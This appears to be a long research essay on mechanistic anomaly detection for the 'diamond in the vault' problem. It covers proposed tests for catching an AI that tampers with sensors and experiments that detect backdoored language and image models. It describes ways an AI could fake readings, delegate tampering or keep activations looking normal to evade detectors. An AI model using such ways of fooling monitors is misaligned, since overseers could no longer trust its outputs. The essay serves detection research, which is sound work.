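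Finding the arguments is the hard part. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* mentions that one might learn them by gradient descent while training the network.

The same paper has a second application that is closer to the problem of two correlated outputs. Suppose we trust a slow network and want to use a fast one that gives similar answers on the training data. We find arguments that explain why the average squared difference between their outputs is small. On a new input, we run only the fast network, then estimate the slow network's output from the fast network's internal computations and the arguments. The estimate should be close to the fast network's output if the reason the networks agreed on the training data still holds, and may differ from it otherwise.

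This case has the advantage of a definite right answer, because we could always run the slow network to check. In the vault case, no test can reveal whether the diamond is really there.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also tests whether the usual reasons are sufficient, but it uses a comparison with trusted inputs instead of a mechanistic explanation.

### The 1 − ε rule

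The best explanation of the training data may include tampering alongside the legitimate mechanisms, even if the data contain no tampered inputs, because tampering may still have had some small probability. That explanation would then account perfectly for the output on a tampered input.

ARC's answer is to be pessimistic about which parts of the explanation are legitimate. The Alignment Research Center proposes the following steps:

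1. Find an explanation of why the diamond often appears safe in the training data.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this effect due to tampering and other bad reasons.
3. Consider every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect in training. Since the bad reasons account for less than ε, one of these consists of exactly the good reasons.
4. On the new input, find the one that accounts for the least. If it accounts for little of the effect, treat the input as abnormal.

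The simplest setting has several separate reasons, only one of which operates at a time. Suppose the diamond appears safe on 90% of training inputs, for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of all training inputs |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 80% |
| A lock stops the thief | 7% |
| A guard stops the thief | 2.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% |

If ε is 1%, we can drop any set of reasons that covers at most 1% of the 90%, or 0.9% of all inputs. Only tampering is rare enough. The results for other values of ε are:

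| ε | Most we can drop | Least explained on a tampered input | Least explained on an input where the guard stops the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45% | All | All |
| 1% | 0.9% | None | All |
| 3% | 2.7% | None | None |

The rule separates tampering from the guard only if ε is between about 0.56% and 2.8%. Nobody has to label tampering as bad, because the rule flags any reason that is rare enough. This is useful when we can't read the explanation, but the rule also flags good reasons that are rare.

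Some inputs may have more than one reason. If an attribution gives the lock 70% of the responsibility and tampering 30%, then with ε at 1% the least favourable sub-explanation accounts for 70% of the effect. The least favourable sub-explanation generally drops reasons that have a much larger share of responsibility on the new input than in training. With many reasons, finding the worst set to drop is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value under a weight limit.

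We can apply the same rule to the covariance in the vault. The full explanation includes four pairs. We must keep (s, s) because it supplies all of the training covariance, and we can drop the other three without explaining any less of that covariance. In case B, the remaining pair explains none of the product. The rule therefore solves the earlier problem that we could include every pair in the explanation and never find an anomaly.

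In 2022, ARC was quite optimistic about extending the rule from separate reasons to more general explanations. It was then working on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network behave differently, in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance of the output on the training set.

### Sub-explanations that can leave out anything

The rule depends on which sub-explanations we allow. Suppose we could divide "nobody tries to steal the diamond" by the time of day, the lighting and the position of every speck of dust. Each of these narrower reasons would cover only a tiny part of the training data, so we could drop any one of them. We could then drop whichever reason applies to a new input, so the rule would flag every new input.

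ARC requires that choosing a sub-explanation be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily. ARC warns that one could otherwise find a plausibly good reason that explains any given instance. Since the rule looks for the sub-explanation that accounts for the least, being able to exclude any given instance seems at least as harmful.

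Even picking terms from a sum may allow too much freedom if the terms can be negative. Suppose an explanation contains 10,000 terms that each average zero in training, and on an ordinary input half of them are 0.01 and half are −0.01, so they cancel out. We can still drop the 5,000 positive terms, which lowers the explained amount by 50. If the product of deviations is 4, the explanation will appear to fail badly under the rule, even though nothing is wrong with the input.

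ARC's 2024 paper describes the same difficulty for heuristic arguments in general. If someone calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, it isn't clear whether an estimator should accept the result or adjust for the selection. ARC suggests penalizing an argument for each calculation it contains, which it calls "surprise accounting". This would favour short explanations over long lists of convenient terms. ARC concedes that the penalty would not stop a cherry-picked argument from misleading an estimator, although it would help in the search for good arguments. For the 1 − ε rule, a similar penalty for each dropped term might help, but that would be a further change to the proposal.

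### A billion good reasons

The rule can also fail when the sub-explanations are of the right kind. ARC imagines a network with a billion equally important mechanisms for predicting that objects stay where they are, and sets ε to one in a billion. On some new input, the diamond appears safe because of one of these mechanisms. We can drop that mechanism and still account for 1 − ε of the training effect, so the rule doesn't distinguish it from tampering.

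ARC expects this type of false alarm to be mild and manageable. But in its own example, the rule would flag every input on which the diamond appears safe, since each depends on one mechanism that we can drop. Making ε slightly smaller removes all these false alarms, but we can do this only if we are confident that tampering is even rarer, which would require an extraordinarily clean training set.

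ARC also suggests having the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons for success resemble the normal mixture. Suppose it produces 1,000 plans, each working through a different mechanism. Dropping one mechanism then removes only a thousandth of the total effect, whereas if all 1,000 plans rely on tampering, dropping tampering removes the entire effect. But if only one plan relies on tampering, dropping tampering also removes only a thousandth, so the test provides little information about any single plan.

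ARC is more worried about the case where the diamond is successfully defended but the training data contained no robberies. A smaller ε doesn't help in that case, because the new mechanism may account for none of the training effect. To fix this, ARC proposes also requiring the sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading on its own.

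## Checking a joint explanation against each output's own explanation

We want an AI to defend the diamond in clever ways. But if the training data contain no robberies, the 1 − ε rule flags a clever defence as well as sensor tampering.

The Alignment Research Center thinks its approach would be worth having even with this flaw. An AI confined to familiar ways of protecting the diamond might still find solutions that no human could understand. If the danger is an AI that behaves well only until it gets a chance to do harm, people could inspect every unfamiliar case.

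Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, described how such inspections might work in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A monitor flags any mechanism that did not occur in training, people check it, and if it is harmless they add it to a list of permitted mechanisms. Xu expects few false alarms as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. He puts the rate at around one in a million for a million training inputs. That is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but the rates for many rare mechanisms can add up. If there are a billion equally common mechanisms, as in ARC's earlier example, a million training inputs would leave about 99.9% of them unseen, and the monitor would flag nearly every new input.

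Inspection also takes time. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth, where we would want the AI to do something nobody has seen before. One reader commented on the forum copy of the Alignment Research Center's note that wanting things done for unusual reasons is the typical important case, which seems right to me. Xu therefore wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but accepts any reason for it being there.

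### The two-sensor test

ARC's remedy uses the fact that both sensors depend on the diamond. Take the sub-explanations that meet two conditions:

- In training, the sub-explanation accounts for at least 1 − ε of the covariance of the two outputs.
- On the new input, it accounts for the camera output and for the plate output, each taken separately.

We then find which of these explanations accounts for the least of the outputs' joint behaviour on the new input. If it accounts for very little, the input may have been tampered with.

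The second condition, which is new, requires us to include whatever produced the good readings on this input, whether that was a defence or a robber. Including a defence also commits us to explaining why the readings agree, because a defence keeps the diamond safe, and we can't explain the training data without the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors. Including a robber's tampering doesn't commit us to this, because tampering reaches the sensors by another route, and we can explain nearly all of the training data while ignoring any agreement that comes from it.

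Xu states the test in terms of how often both sensors are on. Suppose there is a diamond half the time and each sensor is on half the time. Independent sensors would both be on 25% of the time, but these are both on 50% of the time, so their covariance is 0.25. Suppose also that noise can turn each sensor on by mistake, and that it turns both on together for one input in a thousand. If we assume this never happens, we lose only about a thousandth of our explanation of the training data, but on an input where it does happen, we lose the whole explanation. Xu takes that mismatch as the sign that something has changed.

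### A worked example

Let the state of the diamond be s = n + q, where n stands for the absence of a theft and q for a successful defence. Tampering, r, affects both sensors directly:

a = s + r

b = s + r

The quantities n, q and r are independent and have mean 0. Their variances are 1, 0.001 and 0.001, and we set ε to 0.01. The covariance is

Cov(a, b) = Var(s) + Var(r) = 1.001 + 0.001 = 1.002

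so we can drop anything that carries up to 1% of 1.002.

The explanation has two kinds of links. Some pass on the value of a quantity, from n and q to s, and from s and r to each output. The others pass variances on to Cov(a, b), with Var(s) contributing 1.001 and Var(r) contributing 0.001. ARC's sketch of a suitable sub-explanation treats these as separate links, so we can keep the effect of r on each output while dropping its effect on their covariance.

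Suppose a defence has q = 2 and the other two quantities at 0. Both outputs are then 2, and the product of their deviations is 4. Without the second condition, we can drop the link from q to s, because q supplies only 0.1% of the covariance. Our estimate of s is then 0, so we explain none of the product and flag the input.

With the second condition, we can't drop q, because we would then estimate a and b as 0 when both are 2. We can't drop the link from Var(s) to the covariance either, because it accounts for 99.9% of the total. So our estimate of s is 2, and s × s explains the full product of 4.

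For tampering, let r = 2 and the others be 0. The outputs and the product are the same as before. We need the links from r to a and from r to b to explain the two readings. But the link from Var(r) to the covariance carries only 0.1%, so we can drop it. The remaining term, s × s, is 0, so we explain both readings but none of the product.

| Input | Product | Explained under the first condition only | Explained under both conditions |
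|---|---|---|---|
| No theft (n = 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defence (q = 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tampering (r = 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering (r = 2), if Var(r) = 0.02 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A search for unusual internal values would not distinguish the second row from the third, because a value of 2 is 63 standard deviations from the mean for both q and r.

The test fails in the last row. If Var(r) is 0.02, the covariance is 1.021 and tampering contributes 1.96% of it. That is more than we can drop under ε, so we have to keep the link, and r × r explains the whole product. The test fails once Var(r) exceeds about 0.0101.

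We could respond by raising ε to 3%. Under the original rule, doing this in the lock and guard example flagged an honest guard along with the tampering. Here it catches the tampering and still passes the defence, because the link from Var(s) carries 98% of the covariance and we can't drop it at any small ε. I think this is an advantage of the second condition, since ε no longer has to be smaller than the share of every honest but rare cause. It must still be larger than the share of tampering, though, so somebody has to know roughly what that share is. A larger ε also lets us drop minor honest reasons for agreement, such as both sensors reading slightly high on warm days.

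### The network has to compute the right quantity

If we substitute for s, both outputs are n + q + r, so a defence and tampering play the same part in the formula. The test separates them only because the network adds q to n before it calculates either output and adds r afterwards. A network that first computed n + r and then added q would have the same outputs on every input, but the test would pass the tampering and flag the defence. SHAP values depend only on inputs and outputs, so they are of no use here.

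The result also changes if the network computes the state of the diamond twice, as s₁ for one sensor and s₂ for the other. The covariance of s₁ and s₂ is Var(n) + Var(q), with a separate contribution from each source. We can therefore keep the effect of q on both copies, which explains the two readings, and drop q's contribution to the covariance, which is 0.1% of the total. The test then flags the defence again. To prevent this, the explanation would have to treat s₁ and s₂ as the same quantity.

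A good replica causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robber leaves a fake that looks and weighs the same as the diamond. If the network computes "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate", the fake affects both sensors through the usual common cause and passes the test. ARC would presumably respond by using more than two sensors. It stresses in its note that the real world offers a much richer set of relationships for picking out the diamond.

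ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the possibility that the network's calculation contains no usable difference. Its example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, we pick a random smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561.

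The Fermat test goes through the same kind of steps for 561, a Carmichael number, as for the prime 563. In this analogy, passing the test corresponds to good sensor readings, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. The same result then has two quite different reasons, and there is no obvious link to drop. Mathematicians have found better tests that distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, but ARC sees no automatic way to derive one from the Fermat test.

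ARC knows of no example in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and there is no known efficient way to distinguish them. It still guesses that there is only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. (The two-sensor test could work for some networks even if the general claim is false.)

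### Xu's levers and Filan's questions

Xu also explains the test with a network that predicts the readings of two sensors from the positions of five levers. Turning on the first three levers builds a wall that stops an approaching robber. The fourth lever turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. Each lever costs $1 to flip, so an AI that looks for the cheapest way to get two good readings will fake them for $2 instead of building the wall for $3.

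Under this test, we reject the plan that uses levers 4 and 5. Each lever explains only one reading, and nothing in the training data requires us to explain why the readings agree. We accept the plan that builds a wall, even if nobody built one in training. Once we accept that the wall keeps the diamond in place, the usual link between the diamond and the sensors explains why their readings agree.

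Filan objected that because a very capable AI usually gets what it wants, "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" would explain both readings and their agreement in a single step. Xu replied that explanations have to be more detailed, because wanting something does not make it happen. The AI's plan still has to affect the first sensor in one particular way and the second in another. He added that he found this area confusing, and that the test is easier to think about for a network that only makes predictions than for one that chooses actions.

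Filan's objection is more serious if, throughout training, the AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond. That desire would then help explain the training covariance, so we could not drop it. I don't think a single cause of both fakes is the main problem. In the worked example, r already drives both sensors, and the test catches it because r supplies so little of the covariance in training.

Filan also asked about honest actions that change the sensors. For example, an AI might keep the people who watch the camera feeds healthy and alert, making their reports more accurate and more strongly correlated. Xu was not sure whether the test would flag this. He suggested people could make such improvements themselves, one at a time. To add a sixth camera, they would use the first five to confirm that all was well, collect new training data with all six, and base the explanation on that data from then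 on.

In 2022 ARC thought the two-sensor test looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation. But the details depend on how explanations and attributions work in general, so ARC mostly set the test aside until it understood that. Nobody seems to have implemented it since. In ARC's June 2026 overview, mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan. The writer says he can't begin to articulate how it would work, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible. Xu said in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that they would "just get nothing". But if the approach worked at all, he expected it to handle honest but novel actions as well.

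### Half-finished tampering

A related proposal needs neither ε nor a measure of covariance. It relies on the fact that if somebody does only half of the tampering, the sensors will give conflicting readings. If we remove half of the actions in an honest defence, the robber may get away with the diamond, but both sensors will show that it is gone.

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 described this proposal, and his doubts about it, later that year. By his account, ARC expects to need something like it eventually, because everyone there agrees that a comparison with training examples will flag some honest but novel events. We delete some of a plan's actions and check what sensor readings the network then predicts. If any subset of the actions leads to contradictory readings, we reject the plan.

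Xu's levers make a convenient test. The wall uses three levers, so there are eight possible subsets to keep. Only the full set stops the robber. With any other subset, he takes the diamond and both sensors show the loss, so the readings always agree. The tampering plan uses levers 4 and 5. If we keep only lever 4, the first sensor shows a diamond and the second does not.

ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses an earlier version of the idea, searching for plans that closely resemble the proposed one but tamper visibly. ARC objects that covert tampering may be brittle. In its extreme example, an AI first installs a device that will cut the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. If we change any of those actions, the device stops the AI and prevents the tampering, so we never see the sensors disagree. A less contrived case is a chaotic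 environment, where early actions prepare for later ones and a small change to them makes the rest of the plan impossible.

The former ARC researcher's first objection is that nobody has worked out how to delete parts of a plan. If the plan were in English, we could delete sentences without a theory of explanation. The difficult case is a plan in some internal code that people can't read. Explanations of why the plan works might show us how to divide it into meaningful parts, but as far as he knows, nobody at ARC has explored how. He suspects that ARC added the idea after it became clear that the original approach would flag novel events, and he sees little connection to the rest of its research. But he supports cruder experiments that delete or alter parts of a plan at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, to see whether signs of tampering appear.

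Another difficulty is the number of selections, which exceeds 10¹⁵ for a plan with 50 actions. He is not very worried about this, because an efficient search can probably avoid trying them all. In simple cases that is clearly right. If faking each of the two readings takes ten steps and every step is necessary, then deleting any one of the twenty steps spoils one reading and leaves the other intact, so twenty trials are more than enough.

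It is harder to see what to do if the AI hires people to tamper with the sensors. If we delete the payment, they do nothing and both sensors show the theft. If we keep it, they fake both readings, so the sensors agree either way. As he understands it, ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation of the plan instead of parts of the plan. We could then drop "the hired people will tamper with the camera" and keep "the hired people will tamper with the plate".

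That only helps if the explanation contains those two statements. It might say only that the AI paid competent people to make both sensors show a diamond and that competent people usually do what they are paid for, which leaves us nothing to split. He points out that we can't forbid such explanations, because we rely on them all the time. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because it is somebody's job to put it there, even if we don't know how it arrives.

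ARC gives a general reply to counterexamples of this kind while discussing a different defence against tampering. If a hired agent has to do something deliberate to tamper, there must be an efficient way to detect it. ARC thinks it plausible that a method that works when no outside agents are involved could be extended to cover them, and would rather solve that simpler case first. This order is sensible, but it leaves tampering by hired agents unsolved for now. ARC also suggests watching the AI closely for signs that it is delegating the tampering.

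An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant. The former ARC researcher says he has no idea whether deleting that fact from the explanation would make the predicted readings contradict each other. In the vault, it might. The plate measures weight, which depends on gravity, while the camera image of a diamond sitting still depends on it much less. We could end up predicting a normal image but having no prediction for the plate, and so reject an honest plan. We would need a rule against deleting background facts like this, and he knows of none.

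His last objection concerns a robber who also tampers with the cameras. The AI protects the diamond and shields every camera from the robber. If we delete the diamond's protection and the shields on half of the cameras, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the pictures from those cameras, while the others show an empty vault. The cameras disagree, so we reject an honest plan. He reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

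We could avoid this false alarm by deleting only one action at a time. If we delete only the protection of the diamond, every camera correctly shows the theft. If we delete only one camera's shield, that camera shows the robber's fake picture of a diamond, and the other cameras show the real diamond, which is still there. But a dishonest AI could defeat single deletions by giving each step of its tampering a backup.

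### The nanobot case

The former ARC researcher also doubts that training examples can ever cleanly separate novel events from bad ones. Suppose that nanobots, which are microscopic robots, never appeared in the training data. A robber then builds a swarm of them to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any definition would classify the diamond as staying in the vault for the usual reason here and still classify sensor tampering as abnormal.

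The two-sensor test is a possible definition, but its result depends on what the network computes. If both predictions depend on whether the diamond is in its place when the sensors take their readings, the AI's victory passes the test. If they depend on whether anything has disturbed the diamond, the victory may fail, because the robber's nanobots had already lifted the diamond. These two quantities always have the same value in training data without robberies, so we would have to learn from the weights which one the network uses, and it might not be the one we want.

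The second condition may be impossible to meet for events as strange as this, because a sub-explanation contains only links from an explanation of the training data. In the worked example, defences had a small variance in training, so the full explanation could include a link from q to s. But an explanation of data without nanobots doesn't need to mention them, and if it doesn't, no sub-explanation would account for either reading. Xu mentions including whatever mechanism the new action uses, which suggests that we may add links from outside the training explanation. If so, we need a rule for which links we may add, since a link from "the robber has hacked everything" to "the sensors agree" would make the test useless.

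Researchers disagree about how common such cases would be. The former ARC researcher expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber uses a slightly different kind of drill. Others at ARC thought that only something much stranger would cause one. He doubts that the disagreement has a definite meaning yet, because there is no algorithm whose false alarms could be counted.

An ARC researcher who replied to him publicly agreed that false alarms were among the most serious of his objections. The researcher said that Paul Christiano, the first author of ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, still thought they could be overcome. In the short term, the researcher wrote, ARC was concentrating on the more limited goal of getting heuristic arguments to work for neural networks at all.

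## What detection experiments have found

Every test in ARC's plan requires an explanation that nobody can yet produce for a trained network of useful size. A simpler plan that needs no explanation is to run the network on trusted inputs, record its internal activity, and flag any new input that produces activity that departs from the usual pattern.

There is a strong case that a network's activations already contain whatever an explanation would use to distinguish two inputs that lead to the same output by different routes. The network computes its output from its activations, so if the routes differ, the activations must differ somewhere too.

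The vault example supports this. Case B scored 800 on the internal quantities, compared with 3 for an average training input. The score is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of some data after allowing for the data's spread and correlations. Computing it didn't require deriving the covariance, choosing ε or deciding about sub-explanations. It doesn't require finding s, u and v first either, because the distances would be exactly the same if three neurons held s + u, s + v and u + v instead of the separate quantities.

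The plan also needs little compute, and can take as little as one run of the network per input. It will flag genuine but novel events, but so does the 1 − ε rule, and the two-sensor test that might fix this is only a proposal. So anyone who wants to derive covariances from weights should show where the simple detector fails.

As Neyman pointed out, its obvious weakness is that it gives equal weight to every unusual direction, including those with no effect on the output. How much this matters is an empirical question.

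### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a test of this kind in December 2023. Its researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on narrow tasks) to answer questions in two ways. The models answered as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and followed a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob. The answers to Bob prompts are treated as the anomalies. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so either method can produce the same answer, as in the vault example.

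The researchers fit a detector to Alice's answers on easy questions only. They use it to score hard questions from both characters, which shows whether it flags questions just because they are hard. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. EleutherAI's first detector averaged 0.95.

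A detector could get that score by responding only to the word "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used the remaining twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names. For a standard detector on one model, the extra names raised the score on modular addition but lowered it or left it unchanged on every other task.

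They tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average and the best AUROC across detectors for each task.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
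| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Detection is excellent on arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. The "best" columns overstate how well the method works, because one can only pick the best detector after seeing the test results. Some of Llama's scores are low because it never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and implication, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to treat them differently on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly.

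Another problem was that nearly all the easy science questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". The population questions had a similar reversal. Mistral's detectors still worked on the population questions but failed on the science questions.

Johnston and colleagues also report scores for just the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. With Mistral, a detector using Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differ. The detector therefore does not depend on the output being wrong, which is encouraging for cases like the vault.

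But a detector's high score might not depend on the answering method either. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the best detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's almost perfectly on that task. Presumably it was responding to another difference between the prompts, such as the names. This could also explain some of the other high scores in arithmetic.

Detectors do better when they are given the whole test set, without labels, before scoring any of it. The best of these rescales the activations so that the trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the test inputs vary more. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Because these detectors need the whole test set in advance, they can be used to review past behaviour but not to stop the first theft.

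Even a detector at 0.936 is not much use when anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches half the anomalies will also flag about 1.6% of the normal inputs. When one input in 10,000 is anomalous, that means roughly 300 false alarms for each anomaly caught. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests.

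### Measuring effects on the output

One reply to Neyman's objection is to record how much each internal component affects the output, instead of recording its activity. The direct way to measure an effect is to replace a component's activity with its average over trusted inputs, run the network again and see how the output changes. With many components this takes many runs. Attribution patching, a technique from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects together from the slopes of the output:

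estimated effect = Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ) × ∂f/∂hₖ

Here f is the output, hₖ are the component's activations on this input, and mₖ are their averages. One backward calculation through the network gives the slopes for every component.

In the vault, replacing u with its average of 0 changes the camera output by −u, which is the SHAP credit of u with the sign reversed. So a detector that learns the usual range of these effects is a version of the monitor that compares each feature's credit with its usual range. The estimate can fail where an output levels off. For example, if f is the smaller of h and 1, and h is 3, the slope is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0, but replacing h with 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

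EleutherAI's researchers applied the technique to Mistral's attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The output was the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They compared detectors that use these effects with detectors that use plain activations, on the same quirky tasks:

| What the detector uses | Best average, one input at a time | Best average, whole test set |
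|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Effects on the output | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| Effects on the output compared with effects on a probe | 0.853 | 0.864 |

Detectors that used activations had the best average score, and combining activations with effects did not help. Scores varied a lot between tasks, though. The Mahalanobis detector on activations scored at least 0.988 on every task except science, sentiment and implication. Detectors that used effects typically scored around 0.9 on the easier tasks and did notably better than those that used activations on implication. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* calls the results disappointing because none of the new methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

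The 2025 paper has slightly different figures. Effects score slightly higher than activations with Mistral (0.850 against 0.846, using the same scoring rule) and lower with Llama (0.730 against 0.762). A gap of this size that changes sign between models doesn't show that either approach is better. Detectors that use activations also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two such detectors correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation detector and one that used effects.

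The method in the last row of the table comes closest to a joint explanation of any in these comparisons. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the network's answer from an intermediate layer, so the probe's output and the network's output normally agree. For each attention head, they estimated the effect on both outputs and gave the detector the difference between the two effects. If a head affects one output much more than usual and the other no more than usual, that suggests the agreement no longer has its usual source. But the detector only learns from examples which differences are common, and nobody derived why the probe and the network agree.

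EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier and no better than chance on one designed to resist such images. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

### How far trusted examples account for an output

That omission matters because someone who controls a network's training can teach it to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026) doesn't use activations, and instead tests whether the network handles a new input in the same way as a small set of trusted inputs.

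They measure this with influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for a little more. The classical formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on the training example with respect to the weights, ∇φ is the slope of whatever quantity we care about, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is large if the same changes to the weights affect both. For a large network, H is very expensive to handle and usually has no inverse.

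In the newer version, the Melbourne researchers replace the formula with an experiment. They repeatedly make small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values, and record the loss on each input. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights, the losses on those inputs rise and fall together. The researchers correlate the losses on the new input with those on each trusted input and flag the new input if the correlations are low. They don't know the correct answer for a new input, so they measure its loss against the network's own prediction.

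A small version of the vault shows how this works, using changes in the output instead of the loss. Suppose the camera output is w₁s + w₂u, with both weights equal to 1, and we change each weight by an independent random amount of the same typical size. On a trusted input with s = 1 and u = 0.1, the output depends mostly on w₁. Changes in the output on this input have a correlation of 0.995 with those in case A, 0.77 with those in case C and 0.10 with those in case B. The low correlation for case B makes it detectable from the camera output alone.

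The method measures the correlation between two inputs as the weights vary, whereas the covariance of the camera and plate outputs is between two outputs as the input varies. The method therefore does not directly explain why two outputs are correlated.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect low correlations. A backdoor, or hidden trigger, must leave ordinary performance intact, or the network's owner would notice it. It should therefore rely on directions in weight space that barely affect the loss on trusted inputs. If the trusted inputs rely entirely on other directions, the leading term of the covariance is exactly zero. In practice the two sets of directions overlap somewhat, and the researchers work out how much overlap the method can tolerate.

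They tested it on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four sets of images. The score is the average of two things: the fall in the attack's success rate, and 1 minus the fall in normal accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. These are the results when 5% of the training images were poisoned:

| Images | STRIP, the best existing defence overall | New method, one input at a time | New method, whole test set |
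|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

On CIFAR-10 another defence scored 0.931, so the method's lead there is small. The researchers also chose the threshold that maximised each detection method's score, which is impossible in practice without knowing which inputs are attacks. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, their method scored 0.63 and the best alternative scored 0.59. Part of that drop may come from the measure itself, because a backdoor that seldom works produces few successful attacks for a defence to prevent.

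They then fine-tuned language models to give an abnormal reply whenever a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, and the complex one was a fact about the user that the model had to infer. They trained a third model with a penalty that made activations on normal and triggered prompts hard to tell apart. The table gives the AUROC for the new method and four detectors that use activations.

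| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple, late in training | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple, late in training | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, complex | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
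| Gemma 2B, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

These numbers are impressive, and the last two rows are a serious problem for the view that a record of activations is enough. But the triggered replies look nothing like the normal ones, so anyone could catch them by reading them. Since the method measures the loss on whatever the network produces, the low correlations could partly reflect the different text. The image tests are closer to the vault example, because a triggered photograph gets the same ordinary label, such as "airplane", as a photograph of a real airplane. In a map of the correlations for one classifier, triggered and real members of that class formed separate groups.

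The plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* presents the method as free of assumptions that attackers can exploit. That claim goes beyond the experiments. The disguised model was trained to evade detectors that use activations, so the results don't show how the method would perform against a network trained to defeat it. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a harder contest in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

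It is also unclear whether the theory applies to sensor tampering. A backdoor can use weights that matter little on normal inputs. But a network that predicts what a camera will show when a robber hangs a picture in front of it probably uses much of the same knowledge about cameras and light as it does when there is no tampering. Its losses on the two kinds of input might therefore be well correlated.

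The method needs many runs of the network and a trusted set in which both the mechanisms and the outputs are normal. Its developers suggest first using an activation detector that takes little compute, and keeping this method for confirmation. They report that performance declines gradually if up to 5% of the trusted set contains the same trigger.

### Several measurements of one outcome

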